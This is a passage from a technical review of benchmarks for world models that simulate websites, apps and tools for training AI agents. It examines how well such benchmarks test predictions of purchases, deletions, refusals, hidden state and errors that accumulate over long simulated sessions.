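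A small random sample of clicks wouldn't be enough to show that a dataset has no commit steps, the clicks that complete a purchase, deletion or submission. If an auditor checked 1,000 random clicks and found none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a dataset of a million clicks, that would be up to about 3,000 commit steps. It would be more efficient to check every click that sent a request to change data, and only a sample of the others.

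For agents that call software tools, *Davinci-Tool* (2026) similarly separates exploratory sessions that changed records from those that only retrieved information. When a session changed records, it writes new tasks from those records and the difference between the starting and final states. Developers could make the same comparison for a copied website, whose database they can inspect, but not for a live shop.

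*WRIT* (2026) suggests that an audit should also look at what comes before each commit step. Each of its training tasks for tool-using agents contains a single action that changes data, and the agent must look up a lot of information before it can fill in that action's details. An order to an address that the agent must first find in an old message is a harder test than ten repeat orders with saved details, but a simple count of commit steps would give the repeat orders ten times the weight.

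## What benchmarks of next-page prediction measure

A world model trained on few purchases might still use general knowledge to predict the resulting pages correctly, which a benchmark could test. Benchmarks test a model on recorded transitions it hasn't trained on, using a metric to compare each predicted page with the page the real site returned. Most published scores average results over many kinds of action, so their relevance to purchases depends on which errors the metric counts and how many purchases the test contains.

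### Four ways to score a prediction

Structural metrics compare the predicted and real pages element by element. Xiao and colleagues object that these metrics give uniformly low scores on the open web because HTML varies so much. The metrics can also score wrong predictions too high. If a shop refuses a payment by adding two elements to a checkout page of 198, a model that copies the old page still reproduces 99% of the new one.

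Other metrics compare descriptions of what changed. Chae and colleagues, whose model predicts such descriptions, used ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares meanings. Suppose the correct description is "The shop confirms an order for one lamp at $48". A prediction that gives the price as $96 shares nine of the ten words, while "Purchase complete: one lamp, $48" is correct but shares only three. BERTScore handles the paraphrase better, but may not penalise the wrong price much.

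WebWorld-Bench, which Xiao and colleagues built to test their own model, uses a language model as the judge instead. For the factuality score, GPT-4o receives the session so far, the action, the predicted page and the real page. It awards 1, 0.7, 0.4 or 0 points, depending on how fully the prediction shows the action's main effect. For the "Web Turing score", GPT-4o receives the predicted and real pages without labels and picks the more believable one. A score of 50% means it picks the prediction as often as the real page.

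A believable prediction can still be wrong. In the part of WebWorld-Bench where models describe changes in words, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Turing score of any model (63.0%) but the lowest factuality score of the four commercial models (29.4%).

### WebWorld-Bench: the main effect of an action

WebWorld-Bench has nine parts. Four test different page formats (XML, HTML, Markdown and Playwright's own format), and the others cover long sessions, large page changes, small page changes, multiple tabs and descriptions in words. The overall score weights all nine equally, so the four format tests make up four-ninths of it.

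The largest WebWorld model averaged 71.0% for factuality, compared with 71.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40.1% for Qwen3-32B without world-model training. Claude Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Some of the low scores mainly reflect output format. A model that Xiao and colleagues trained on Chae and colleagues' data averaged only 11.1%, but it had learned to describe changes, while most of the test requires whole pages.

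The scores don't separate purchases or deletions from other actions. The closest to a breakdown by action is the part on small changes, where a WebWorld model had the best factuality score, 87.7%. That is encouraging for details such as a changed quantity, but Xiao and colleagues' examples are opening a dropdown menu and ticking a checkbox, which have no lasting effect.

Xiao and colleagues checked the judge by having Claude Opus 4.1 rescore seven of the models. The order stayed the same, but some gaps changed. Gemini 3 Pro led the smallest WebWorld model by 0.2 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 5.2 with Claude. GPT-4o's predictions scored 59.5% when GPT-4o judged them and 51.6% when Claude did. The check left out both the largest WebWorld model and Claude Opus 4.1, so it doesn't confirm that those two perform equally well.

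Agreement between judges also can't reveal a weakness in the instructions they share. Under the factuality instructions, the judge should ignore minor differences in content unrelated to the action's main effect. If the real page confirms an order for $48 and the prediction confirms one for $96, a judge could decide that the main effect is a confirmed order and give the prediction full marks. It could do the same if the prediction showed a message sent to the wrong recipient. A careful judge might treat the amount or the recipient as part of the main effect, but the instructions leave that to the judge.

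Scoring is also a problem when a site refuses an action, because the judge is instructed to check whether the prediction shows the action's expected effect. After a click on "Place order", a predicted confirmation page would show the expected effect even if the real shop had declined the card. The judge has the real page as a reference and may well catch the mistake, but Xiao and colleagues don't test how often it does.

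The test data comes from the same collection process as the training data. Xiao and colleagues kept the two sets apart, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But if the filters and the bans on payments removed most purchases and refusals from the training data, they probably did the same to the test data. Xiao and colleagues don't give the number of test transitions, so readers can't estimate how many commit steps remain.

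### AgentWorldBench: separate checks for errors

AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, takes its test data from different sources than the training data. Five leading models attempted tasks from nine established benchmarks in real environments, and recordings of their attempts provide the correct answers. The test has 2,170 predictions across seven kinds of environment. Web pages, phone screens and desktop screens each make up 9.2%, or about 200 predictions. For these three, the team favoured harder steps over simple ones such as typing into a field.

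The judge, GPT-5.2, scores pages on the same five qualities used in the model's training, so a well-made false confirmation page can still get most of the points. Two other judge models ranked the world models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

The team's rules are stricter than WebWorld-Bench's about some details. Content that the session fully determines must match exactly, which should include a total carried over from the basket. Facts that were true before the session began only have to be plausible, because the model may have no access to them. For example, if a card has expired but no page has shown its expiry date, a judge following this rule could accept a predicted confirmation even though the real shop refused the order. The rule may matter less for web pages, where the judge's instructions focus on visible text, page elements and navigation.

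The team also wrote programs to check particular abilities. The error-handling programs test whether the model predicts an error when the real environment produced one. The long-context programs test whether later predictions reflect earlier actions, such as a database query that follows a change to the database. The table gives results for web pages.

| Model | Judge's overall score | Error handling | Long-context consistency |
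|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4 | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.8 | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before world-model training | 48.6 | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 51.0 | 84.5% | 82.0% |

The judge's overall score is a poor guide to error handling. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are less than half a point apart overall but 20 points apart on error handling. World-model training raised the larger Qwen model's overall score by only 2.4 points but its error handling by 16.5. That 16.5-point gain is the best sign in any of these benchmarks that training can teach a model to predict refusals on web pages. On phone screens, however, the same training lowered long-context consistency from 73.8% to 64.9%.

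These checks may not apply to declined payments. The team's examples of errors are invalid operations, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist or writing to a read-only location. The team kept only steps with largely predictable outcomes, which would exclude many refusals that depend on data missing from the model's input. It also dropped any check whose results conflicted with the judge's scores, so the remaining checks can't be used to find the judge's errors.

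### EnvSimBench: predicting changes to stored records

A web world model predicts a confirmation page but not the order in the shop's database. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, test whether language models can predict the database too. Their benchmark uses calls to software tools, such as marking a task as complete or returning rented equipment, instead of web pages. For each call, the model receives all the stored data and the program code that the call will run. It predicts the message the tool will return and a list of changes to the data. A program applies those changes and compares the result with what the real tool did:

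$$\text{CM} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the stored data before the call, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted list of changes, and $s'$ is the actual data after the call. A prediction with even one wrong field counts as wrong.

EnvSimBench comes closest of the benchmarks described here to grouping results by the effect of the action. The table shows the range of scores across seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

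| Effect of the call | Cases | Stored data predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, nothing changes | 20 | 100% |
| Accepted, nothing changes | 80 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4–28% |

A model that always predicted "no change" would get the first 100 cases right and score 25% overall. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning barely helped. Scores on calls that changed data rose from 10–23% to 19–25%.

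An agent reading only the returned message would often have no reason to suspect an error. Four of the models still predicted the message exactly in 50% to 64% of the cases where a call changed three or more things and the model got the data wrong. The models were especially likely to omit new records created as a side effect of the main action, such as a log entry for returned equipment. In a shop, this would be like predicting the order but omitting the change in stock.

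Exact matching understates the models' accuracy because some fields record when the real program ran, which a model can't predict. On calls with three or more changes, such fields appear in 28% of GPT-5.4's failures. If the model got everything else right in all those cases, its score on these calls would rise from 19% to about 42%.

Some models make the opposite mistake to WebWorld's overly optimistic predictions and reject actions that would succeed. In one case, the real tool accepted a call that added three wildlife observations. Three models wrongly rejected the latitudes as invalid, and a fourth rejected the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart. A simulator that makes such errors could teach an agent to give up or retry when the real action would have succeeded.

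EnvSimBench shows that a correct message is weak evidence that a model has worked out what the action did, even when the model has all the relevant data and code. These results don't measure how often a web world model gets a confirmation page wrong, because models in EnvSimBench don't have to generate pages, and web world models don't have to output a database.

### Dual Exam: changing one thing and nothing else

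A model predicting the next page can fail to make the requested change, or make it but damage the rest of the page. *Dual Exam* (October 2026) tests image and video generation models for both errors. Each test gives the model a fixed sequence of actions, then checks that every requested change happened and that earlier results remained in place. Of the 400 cases, 50 are on the web.

In one shopping case, the actions are to search for a Google Pixel 7, switch on a "Buy on Google" filter, choose 128 GB of storage and the colour Snow, and open the sorting menu. Each new page must keep all the earlier choices. One video model, MiniMax H3, ended by replacing the page with a dialog. In a Minesweeper case, the model must place flags on particular squares without moving or erasing any other flags.

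The best model, GPT-Image-2, scored 16.5 out of 100 on the web cases in *Dual Exam*. MiniMax H3 scored 3.7 there but 53.8 on tasks involving physical manipulation, so skill at generating realistic scenes doesn't carry over to web pages. *Dual Exam* excludes text-only models, so the scores don't apply to WebWorld or to the text output of Qwen-AgentWorld.

The same method would work for text models that predict checkout pages. After an agent changes the quantity from one lamp to two, the quantity and the total should change, while the delivery address and payment card should stay the same. The test needs a precise definition of what should stay the same, because one edit can properly cause several changes. The shopping case ends at the sorting menu, so it doesn't test a purchase.

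### How many commit steps a test needs

Even under a strict metric, a model can score well while predicting commit steps such as purchases badly, if the test contains few of them. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 transitions are commit steps, a model that gets only those 10 wrong scores 99%.

Reporting the commit steps separately would help, but ten are too few. If a model has a true error rate of $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is therefore

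$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A model that passes all ten tests could still get about 26% of purchases wrong. On EnvSimBench's 20 refused calls, all seven models correctly predicted that the stored data wouldn't change, but their error rate on such predictions could still be as high as about 14%. Their predicted messages were less reliable. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that a workout had been scheduled when the real tool had refused the call.

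To show that the error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 tests without an error, or about 470 with one error. Showing this separately for accepted orders, refused orders, deletions and sent messages would take about 300 error-free tests of each, or 1,200 in total. If commit steps make up 1% of recorded transitions, a random sample would need 30,000 transitions to include 300 of them, so collecting them deliberately makes more sense.

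A good model could easily fail such a test, since a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of handling 300 orders without an error. The test also has to cover many shops, because 300 orders at one shop provide little evidence about the others.

### A test for commit steps

A working copy of a website can provide correct answers for testing predictions about purchases and deletions, because testers can read its database before and after each click. A commit-step test would give the world model a recorded session from the copy that ends with a click such as "Place order". The model would predict the next page, then the pages that follow when the agent opens the order history or tries to cancel. A program would check five facts in the predicted pages against what happened in the copy.

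| What the program checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Object | The agent deletes "Invoice April", but the model shows "Invoice March" as deleted |
| Amount and recipient | The model confirms $96 instead of $48, or shows the wrong delivery address |
| Success or refusal | The model confirms an order that the shop refused |
| Reversibility | The model lets the agent cancel an order after dispatch, when the shop no longer allows it |
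| Effects on later pages | The order history lists one lamp after the agent bought two |

A prediction should pass only if every fact that applies is correct. Wording and layout shouldn't count, because a well-written page could then make up for a wrong amount. The test should include many refusals, because a model that confirms everything would pass every case where the shop accepts the order. False confirmations and false refusals should have separate scores, since they teach an agent different bad habits.

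When a site refuses an action because of something no page has shown, such as an expired card, scoring a single prediction as right or wrong partly measures luck. Testers could add an account page that shows the expiry date, or generate many predictions and compare the share of refusals with the real share. StateAliasBench, a separate benchmark, isolates the problem of data missing from the screen.

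None of the four benchmarks runs this whole test, though each covers part of it.

| Part of the test | WebWorld-Bench | AgentWorldBench | EnvSimBench | *Dual Exam* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, amount and recipient | Within one overall judgement | Within the judge's marks | Exact check of stored data | Checks of particular items, such as filters |
| Success or refusal | Within one overall judgement | Separate error checks | 20 refused calls | Not in the shopping case |
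| Reversibility | No separate check | No separate check | No separate check | No separate check |
| Effects on later pages | Within the long-session part | Separate checks | None, as each case is a single step | Checks across a sequence of images |

Reversibility is the largest gap in these benchmarks, and it would be fairly easy to test on a copy of an online shop. Testers could place the same order twice, mark one as dispatched, and have the world model predict what happens when the agent tries to cancel each one.

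## Controlled tests of actions that depend on data not shown on the screen

A shop's order page can look the same before and after the warehouse sends the parcel, but "Cancel order" works only before the parcel is sent. A world model that receives just the page and the click can't tell which outcome to predict, however well its developers trained it. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing and introduces StateAliasBench, which tests for it with matched pairs of sessions from real Android apps.

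Desktop software has the same problem. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. The contents of the clipboard usually don't appear at all.

### Why a single prediction can't fit two outcomes

gWorld, the phone model from Koh and colleagues, reads only the current screen and the action. That is enough only if the current screen contains everything that affects the outcome. Let $h^A$ and $h^B$ be two histories, each a sequence of screens and actions up to the present. They are aliased if

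$$O_t(h^A) = O_t(h^B) \quad \text{but} \quad P^a_{h^A} \neq P^a_{h^B} \text{ for at least one action } a$$

Here $O_t(h)$ is the current screen, and $P^a_h$ gives the probability of each possible next screen when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$.

Suppose two agents each tap the bin icon beside "Invoice March". Agent A confirms the deletion and Agent B cancels it. Both then open the same empty search box and type the file's name. A's phone displays "No matches", while B's displays the file. A model that receives only the search box and the typing must give "No matches" the same probability $q$ in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, its expected loss is

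$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 q \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-q)$$

The lowest possible loss is 1 bit, at $q = 1/2$. A model whose input showed whether the agent had confirmed the deletion could reduce the loss to zero.

If 90% of agents confirm, the best shared prediction is $q = 0.9$ and the average loss falls to 0.47 bits, but a model that outputs its most likely page is now wrong every time an agent has cancelled.

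The general argument is short. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of the two cases, the extra loss from using one prediction $q$ for both is at least

$$\min_q \sum_{b \in \{A,B\}} \pi_b \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^a_{h^b} \,\|\, q\big) > 0$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the loss added when a prediction differs from the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A single $q$ can't be identical to two different distributions, so some of this loss always remains, even with a larger model or more training data.

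### How StateAliasBench builds its pairs

StateAliasBench contains 800 pairs from 25 templates, with 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state: stored files, the clipboard, ordered lists such as a music queue, and timers. In a clipboard template, for example, the two sessions copy different text, then open the same blank note and paste. In a timer template, one session leaves a timer running and the other pauses it, then both wait and open the phone's notifications.

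A program runs both sessions in the real apps and reads the hidden state directly from the phone. It keeps a pair only if the screens and the next action match, the hidden states differ, and the action leads to different results. The researchers replayed one pair from each template three times. All 150 runs gave the expected result, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

By the template counts, 93 of the 800 pairs depend on whether the agent deleted a file earlier in the session. In all of them, the model must predict what happens when the agent later searches or opens a folder. These pairs therefore test whether a model accounts for an earlier deletion, but not whether it can predict what tapping "Delete" will do.

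The researchers tested Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which both write the next phone screen as HTML. A pair counts as correct only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs, with Code2World first and gWorld second.

| Input to the world model | Stored files | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and action only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
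| With the raw history | 2.0 / 14.0 | 51.0 / 46.0 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 13.3 / 15.4 |
| With the recovered state | 80.0 / 84.0 | 85.0 / 84.0 | 71.5 / 68.0 | 81.0 / 86.5 | 79.4 / 80.6 |
| With the true state | 85.0 / 93.0 | 100 / 98.0 | 84.0 / 84.5 | 95.0 / 100 | 91.0 / 93.9 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the test's design, because the model receives an identical request in both halves of each pair. A model that always gives the same answer to the same request can't get both right. The scores for single sessions are more informative about what the models guessed. On stored files, where one fixed answer can be right at most half the time, gWorld was right in 42% of sessions and Code2World in 29%. Neither model ever correctly guessed the pasted text or the order of a list.

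Adding the raw history helped mainly with the clipboard, probably because the model only has to find the copied text and repeat it. A timer requires arithmetic, and a reordered queue requires keeping track of several moves. The history also made some predictions worse, lowering Code2World's accuracy on single file sessions from 29% to 12%.

A long history may still be useful to a world model despite these scores. Code2World and gWorld were trained on single screens, so a full history is unfamiliar input for them. Models trained on whole sessions may do much better. The Qwen team's larger model, for example, passed most of AgentWorldBench's long-context checks on web pages, though those checks weren't built from matched pairs.

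### Recovering the hidden state from the history

The method behind the third row adds a second, smaller model based on Qwen3.5-2B. This estimator reads the earlier screens and actions and writes the hidden state in a fixed format. For a deleted file it would write:

`{"source_exists": false, "destination_exists": false}`

The researchers first trained a separate specialist for each kind of hidden state, using 2,538 examples in total. They then trained the single estimator on the same examples. Three-quarters of its loss was based on the correct answer and one-quarter on the relevant specialist's predicted probabilities. The estimator recovered the exact state in 88.6% of sessions. The two world models received no further training.

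The estimator's mistakes cause mistakes in the predicted screen. When two versions of the estimator were compared, both recovered the wrong state for at least one session in 73 pairs, and Code2World got none of those pairs right. Unfamiliar apps also cause errors. When the researchers moved the sessions partly or wholly into other apps, accuracy was 75.5% for files and 72% for timers.

The scores of 79% and 81% depend heavily on a further step, in which fixed rules combine the recovered state with the next action, work out the result and write it into the world model's prompt. If a timer has 300 seconds left and the agent waits 360, the rules determine that it has gone off. The prompt then includes an instruction to draw a notification with the words "Time's up" and a "Stop" button. The true-state test uses the same rules, so the last row of the table is an upper bound for the whole system,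 including the rules.

The researchers used the specialists' recovered states for files and timers to test how much the rules contribute. The table again shows the percentage of correct pairs, with Code2World first.

| What the prompt contains | Stored files | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered state and a general description of how it affects the screen | 1.0 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |
| The same, plus the action's result | 4.0 / 14.5 | 0 / 0 |
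| The same, plus a description of the screen's layout | 26.0 / 40.5 | 0.5 / 22.5 |
| Full prompt, rewritten to suit each world model | 78.5 / 85.5 | 84.0 / 88.5 |

The world models almost always failed when given the recovered state without its consequences. Strict layout requirements explain little of the problem, at least in the third row, where ignoring them would add no more than 2.5 points to any score. In the full system, the estimator tracks what has happened, the rules determine what the next action does, and the world model draws the specified screen.

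This is a reasonable way to build a simulator, but it is weak evidence that a world model can reason from a hidden fact when given one. To simulate cancellations at a shop, developers would need to write a rule for when the shop accepts them, and so would be writing part of the shop's software themselves.

### Small gains on everyday phone tasks

The researchers also tested the method on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working Android apps. The agent proposed three actions, Code2World predicted the screen after each, and the agent chose one. Only Code2World received the recovered state.

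| Agent | Tasks completed alone | With Code2World | With Code2World and recovered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 | 52 | 55 |

*The GUI Is Not the State* reports relative gains of 66% and 75% from the last step, which amount to two and three extra tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the recovered state turned three failures into successes and caused no new failures. If the recovered state had no real effect, all three changes would be improvements one time in eight. The evidence for a real effect is somewhat stronger than those odds suggest, because the three tasks involved deleting, moving and copying files, operations the estimator had trained on.

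In the deletion task, the agent had to delete `q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3`. Without the recovered state, Code2World predicted a screen containing a different file, `q2a8_banana.mp3`. The agent scrolled on and eventually ran out of steps. With the recovered state, the agent searched, found the right file and deleted it.

### What the history contains and what only the server holds

The two histories in every StateAliasBench pair differ, so a careful reader could work out the hidden state from the history. All the tested facts are stored on the phone, and the model predicts only one step ahead. The benchmark doesn't include payments or remote accounts, where an action's result may depend on facts the agent has never encountered.

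*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that web agents often receive only the open tab or part of a page and must infer the rest of the site's state from their history. That works only for facts that have left some trace there. *The GUI Is Not the State* gives a formula that separates the two cases. A world model's expected loss is the sum of three parts:

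$$\underbrace{H(O_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t)}_{\text{unknown even from the full history}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(H_t; O_{t+1} \mid O_t, U_t, A_t)}_{\text{in the history but missing from the input}} \;+\; \underbrace{\epsilon_{\text{WM}}}_{\text{the model's own error}}$$

$H_t$ is the full history, and $U_t$ is any information the model receives besides the screen and action. Recovering the hidden state can shrink the second part and better training can shrink the third, but neither affects the first.

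Suppose an agent tries to pay a $200 bill and no page in the session has shown the account balance. If half of all such accounts hold less than $200, even a perfect model that reads the whole session can only predict a 50% chance of refusal. If the agent opens the account page first and it shows $150, a good model should use that earlier page to predict that the bank will refuse the payment.

Most hidden facts that matter for consequential actions have a part that history can supply and a part that it can't.

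| Fact | What the session's history can supply | What only the server holds |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier deletion | Whether the agent confirmed or cancelled it | Whether a colleague has since restored the file |
| Account balance | The last balance shown, minus the agent's own payments | Other payments since then |
| Stock | The number shown on the product page, minus what the agent bought | Other customers' orders |
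| Permissions | Roles and refusals that have already appeared | The access rules, and any changes an administrator has made |

A simulator used only for practice can make up a plausible balance instead of using the true one. As long as later pages stay consistent with it, the agent can still learn to check the account before paying. But the simulation can't be used to predict whether a particular customer's payment will succeed.

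### Hidden rules in business software

The best evidence on data held on the server comes from ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and IT problems. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee and receives a success message. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. A second workflow then removes equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent receives no sign of either change.

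Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32% of 50 tasks when it received only such messages, and 4% without breaking any of the task's constraints. When it also received a log of every database change, these figures rose to 58% and 30%, so missing information was clearly part of the problem. Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict the log itself. All scored below 30%, typically leaving out side effects in other tables.

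*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard et al., 2026) measures how much of this difficulty comes from not knowing the business rules. On its benchmark, CascadeBench, a model predicts which database fields an action will change and to what values. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the total number of distinct changes in the prediction and the real record. Models scored 38% to 51% when the prompt included the relevant rules and 7% to 12% when it didn't.

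Training on recorded changes didn't make up for the missing rules. With the rules in the prompt, a trained version of the Gemma model scored 91.6% on test data similar to its training data but only about 41% on CascadeBench's unfamiliar configurations. Without the rules, it scored 12%. A world model trained on one company's system could therefore make confident mistakes about another's, even where their screens are identical.

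Nair and colleagues had more success when models looked up the rules in the live system before predicting, without carrying out the action. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32% this way, compared with 11% without the rules and 40% with them supplied. Some results also depend on the order in which the system runs conflicting rules, which its settings don't fully show.

Models that look up rules need permission to read them, and without it they do no better than models that can't look up rules at all. A company's own agent may have that permission. A customer's shopping agent can read a published returns policy, but it can't see the shop's fraud checks or the bank's reasons for declining a card.

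## How errors grow over long simulated sessions

StateAliasBench tests a world model on one generated screen at a time, always starting from a real screen. In a practice session, the model has to continue from pages it generated itself, so a mistake on one page can carry over to the next.

A developer can test the model's prediction at step 20 in two ways. In a true-history test, the model receives the 19 earlier pages as the real site returned them. In a free-running test, the model generates those pages itself, so the result includes the effect of its earlier mistakes.

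Xiao and colleagues tested WebWorld on long sessions by giving it the full, true interaction history from recorded sessions of more than ten steps. The largest WebWorld model scored 77.0% for factuality, six points above its average for the whole benchmark, so it can evidently use a long and correct history. The test doesn't measure how well the model performs when the history contains its own errors.

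A model can predict single steps accurately but do badly over a long session. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark that uses sequences of symbols, explains that after an early mistake, the model's next input may be unlike its training data, even if its error rate on true histories is small. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares two versions of a simulator for a four-legged robot, one trained on true histories and the other on its own predictions. The version trained on true histories was slightly more accurate one step ahead, but after 368 steps its error was 5.9 times as large as the other version's.

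### How one wrong quantity spreads

Suppose an agent has to buy two lamps at $48 each. At step 4, it clicks "+" beside the quantity, which in a real shop would change the 1 to a 2. The world model still shows 1.

| Step | Agent's action | Page in a real shop | Page in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clicks "+" in the cart | 2 lamps, $96 | 1 lamp, $48 |
| 6 | Opens the checkout | Total: $96 | Total: $48 |
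| 9 | Clicks "Place order" | Confirms 2 lamps | Confirms 1 lamp |
| 10 | Opens "My orders" | 2 lamps, $96 | 1 lamp, $48 |

After step 4, each prediction follows correctly from the page before it. A true-history test would count one error in these four steps, because the model would receive the real cart before predicting the checkout. In a free-running test, all four pages are wrong.

The mistake also affects what the agent learns. A judge model that reads the order record would fail the agent for buying one lamp, even though the agent clicked correctly. If the agent notices the problem and clicks "+" again, it succeeds in the simulation and learns to click twice, which would lead it to buy three lamps in a real shop.

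### Tests that let errors accumulate

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same predictions. In each of the 255 scenarios, a language model receives the code of a small service, such as a shopping cart or a bank ledger, a record of earlier calls to it, and a description of one change to the code or the stored data. The model predicts the responses to 40 further calls, and a program runs the service to check them. The main score counts only the responses that the change alters, because a predictor that ignored the change would still get 75.7% of all responses right. The table shows the range across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

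| What the prompt contains for the calls since the change | Altered responses predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Correct responses | 54.3–61.7% |
| Nothing | 23.2–29.0% |
| The model's own predictions | 24.8–33.2% |

When the models worked from their own predictions, they got at most 1.2% of scenarios entirely right. The last two rows suggest that losing correct feedback explains most of the drop, although Zhang concludes that errors compound. Models that saw their own faulty predictions did about as well as models that saw none. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt with the model's own predictions covers only the latest 20 calls. But the explanation fits how websites work, since a real shop, unlike a simulation, shows the correct cart on every page.

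Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested complete tasks. Agents first worked inside a world model, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the executed environment. Their consistency ratio compares the two success rates:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate of agents acting in the executed environment}}$$

The environments were three text games and WebShop, an online shop built for research. The results are for a world model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column shows the average over seven agents.

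| Environment | Next state exactly right, given a true history | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

One-step accuracy predicted the replay results poorly. TextWorld had the lowest accuracy but a high ratio, partly because exact matching counts a reworded description as an error. A second world model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reached a ratio of 0.76 in WebShop.

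The WebShop simulation underestimated agents' success rate on average. Agents completed 30.2% of tasks in the shop itself and 21.8% inside the Qwen-based model, and 20.1% succeeded on replay. Most of the loss therefore came from tasks that agents failed in the simulation but could have completed in the shop. False successes seem to have been less common, though averages can hide errors that cancel out.

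*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the quality of predicted web pages by the number of steps into the simulation, which helps show when a session goes wrong. Its world model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on recordings of real websites. GPT-4o scored each page from 0 to 100 on whether it made sense and fit as a result of the action.

| Step in the simulation | Trained world model | GPT-4o as world model, without special training |
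|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 37.4 |
| 4 or later | 45.3 | 37.5 |

The trained model's lead shrank from 33 points to 8. GPT-4o's scores barely changed, so the later pages probably weren't just harder to predict. The trained model probably lost accuracy because it had learned from real pages and now had to work from generated ones. Its score fell sharply over the first three steps and then levelled off, whereas simple compounding would produce a steady decline.

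Fang and colleagues still generate practice sessions of up to seven steps. They argue that invented content does little harm because the agent has to learn which action to choose, not what the next page will contain. They also argue that it may add useful variety. This reasoning is reasonable for an invented headline on a news site but poor for a cart total, because the right action depends on whether the total is correct.

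When Ding and colleagues varied the length of the simulated sessions used to train DynaWeb's agents, sessions of about four or five steps worked best. Very short sessions end before the agent can finish a task, while long ones contain more errors. Their one-step results help separate these two effects. DynaWeb's world model matched 97% of changes within a page. However, about 36% of the test actions opened a substantially different page, and a judge model rated 12% of its predictions of those pages completely wrong, or about 4% of all steps. If that rate stayed constant, about 20% of five-step sessions and 59% of 20-step sessions would contain at least one completely wrong page.

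Accuracy can also decline much more slowly. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often ordinary language models passed checks on the simulated state in text environments. Their pass rate fell from 96.1% in the first five turns to 89.4% after turn 25, so their failure rate still nearly tripled, from 3.9% to 10.6%.

### Forgotten changes, invented content and pages that don't exist

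The wrong cart quantity is a forgotten change, meaning that later pages don't reflect something the agent did. These errors are hard to spot when the action produces no visible response. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file in a terminal. The command may print nothing, but a later attempt to open the file should fail.

Invented content is information that neither the session nor the real site supports, such as a product the shop doesn't sell. A world model has to invent some things because it can't access the shop's catalogue. In WebShop, varied search results were the main cause of inconsistent sessions. An agent might choose a lamp that exists only in the simulation, and its later clicks would then fail on replay.

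A simulation can also drift to pages the site doesn't have. For example, a world model might add an "Edit order" page after the confirmation, because many shops have one. Each page would look normal, but the agent would be practising a procedure that the real shop doesn't offer. A true-history test can easily miss this, because it returns the model to a real page after every prediction.

The same session can contain all of these errors. If the simulator forgets the second lamp and then offers an "Edit order" page, the agent can fix the quantity after paying. In the real shop, it might have to cancel the order or place another one.

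### Remedies and the evidence for them

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways to limit accumulated errors and concludes that none eliminates them.

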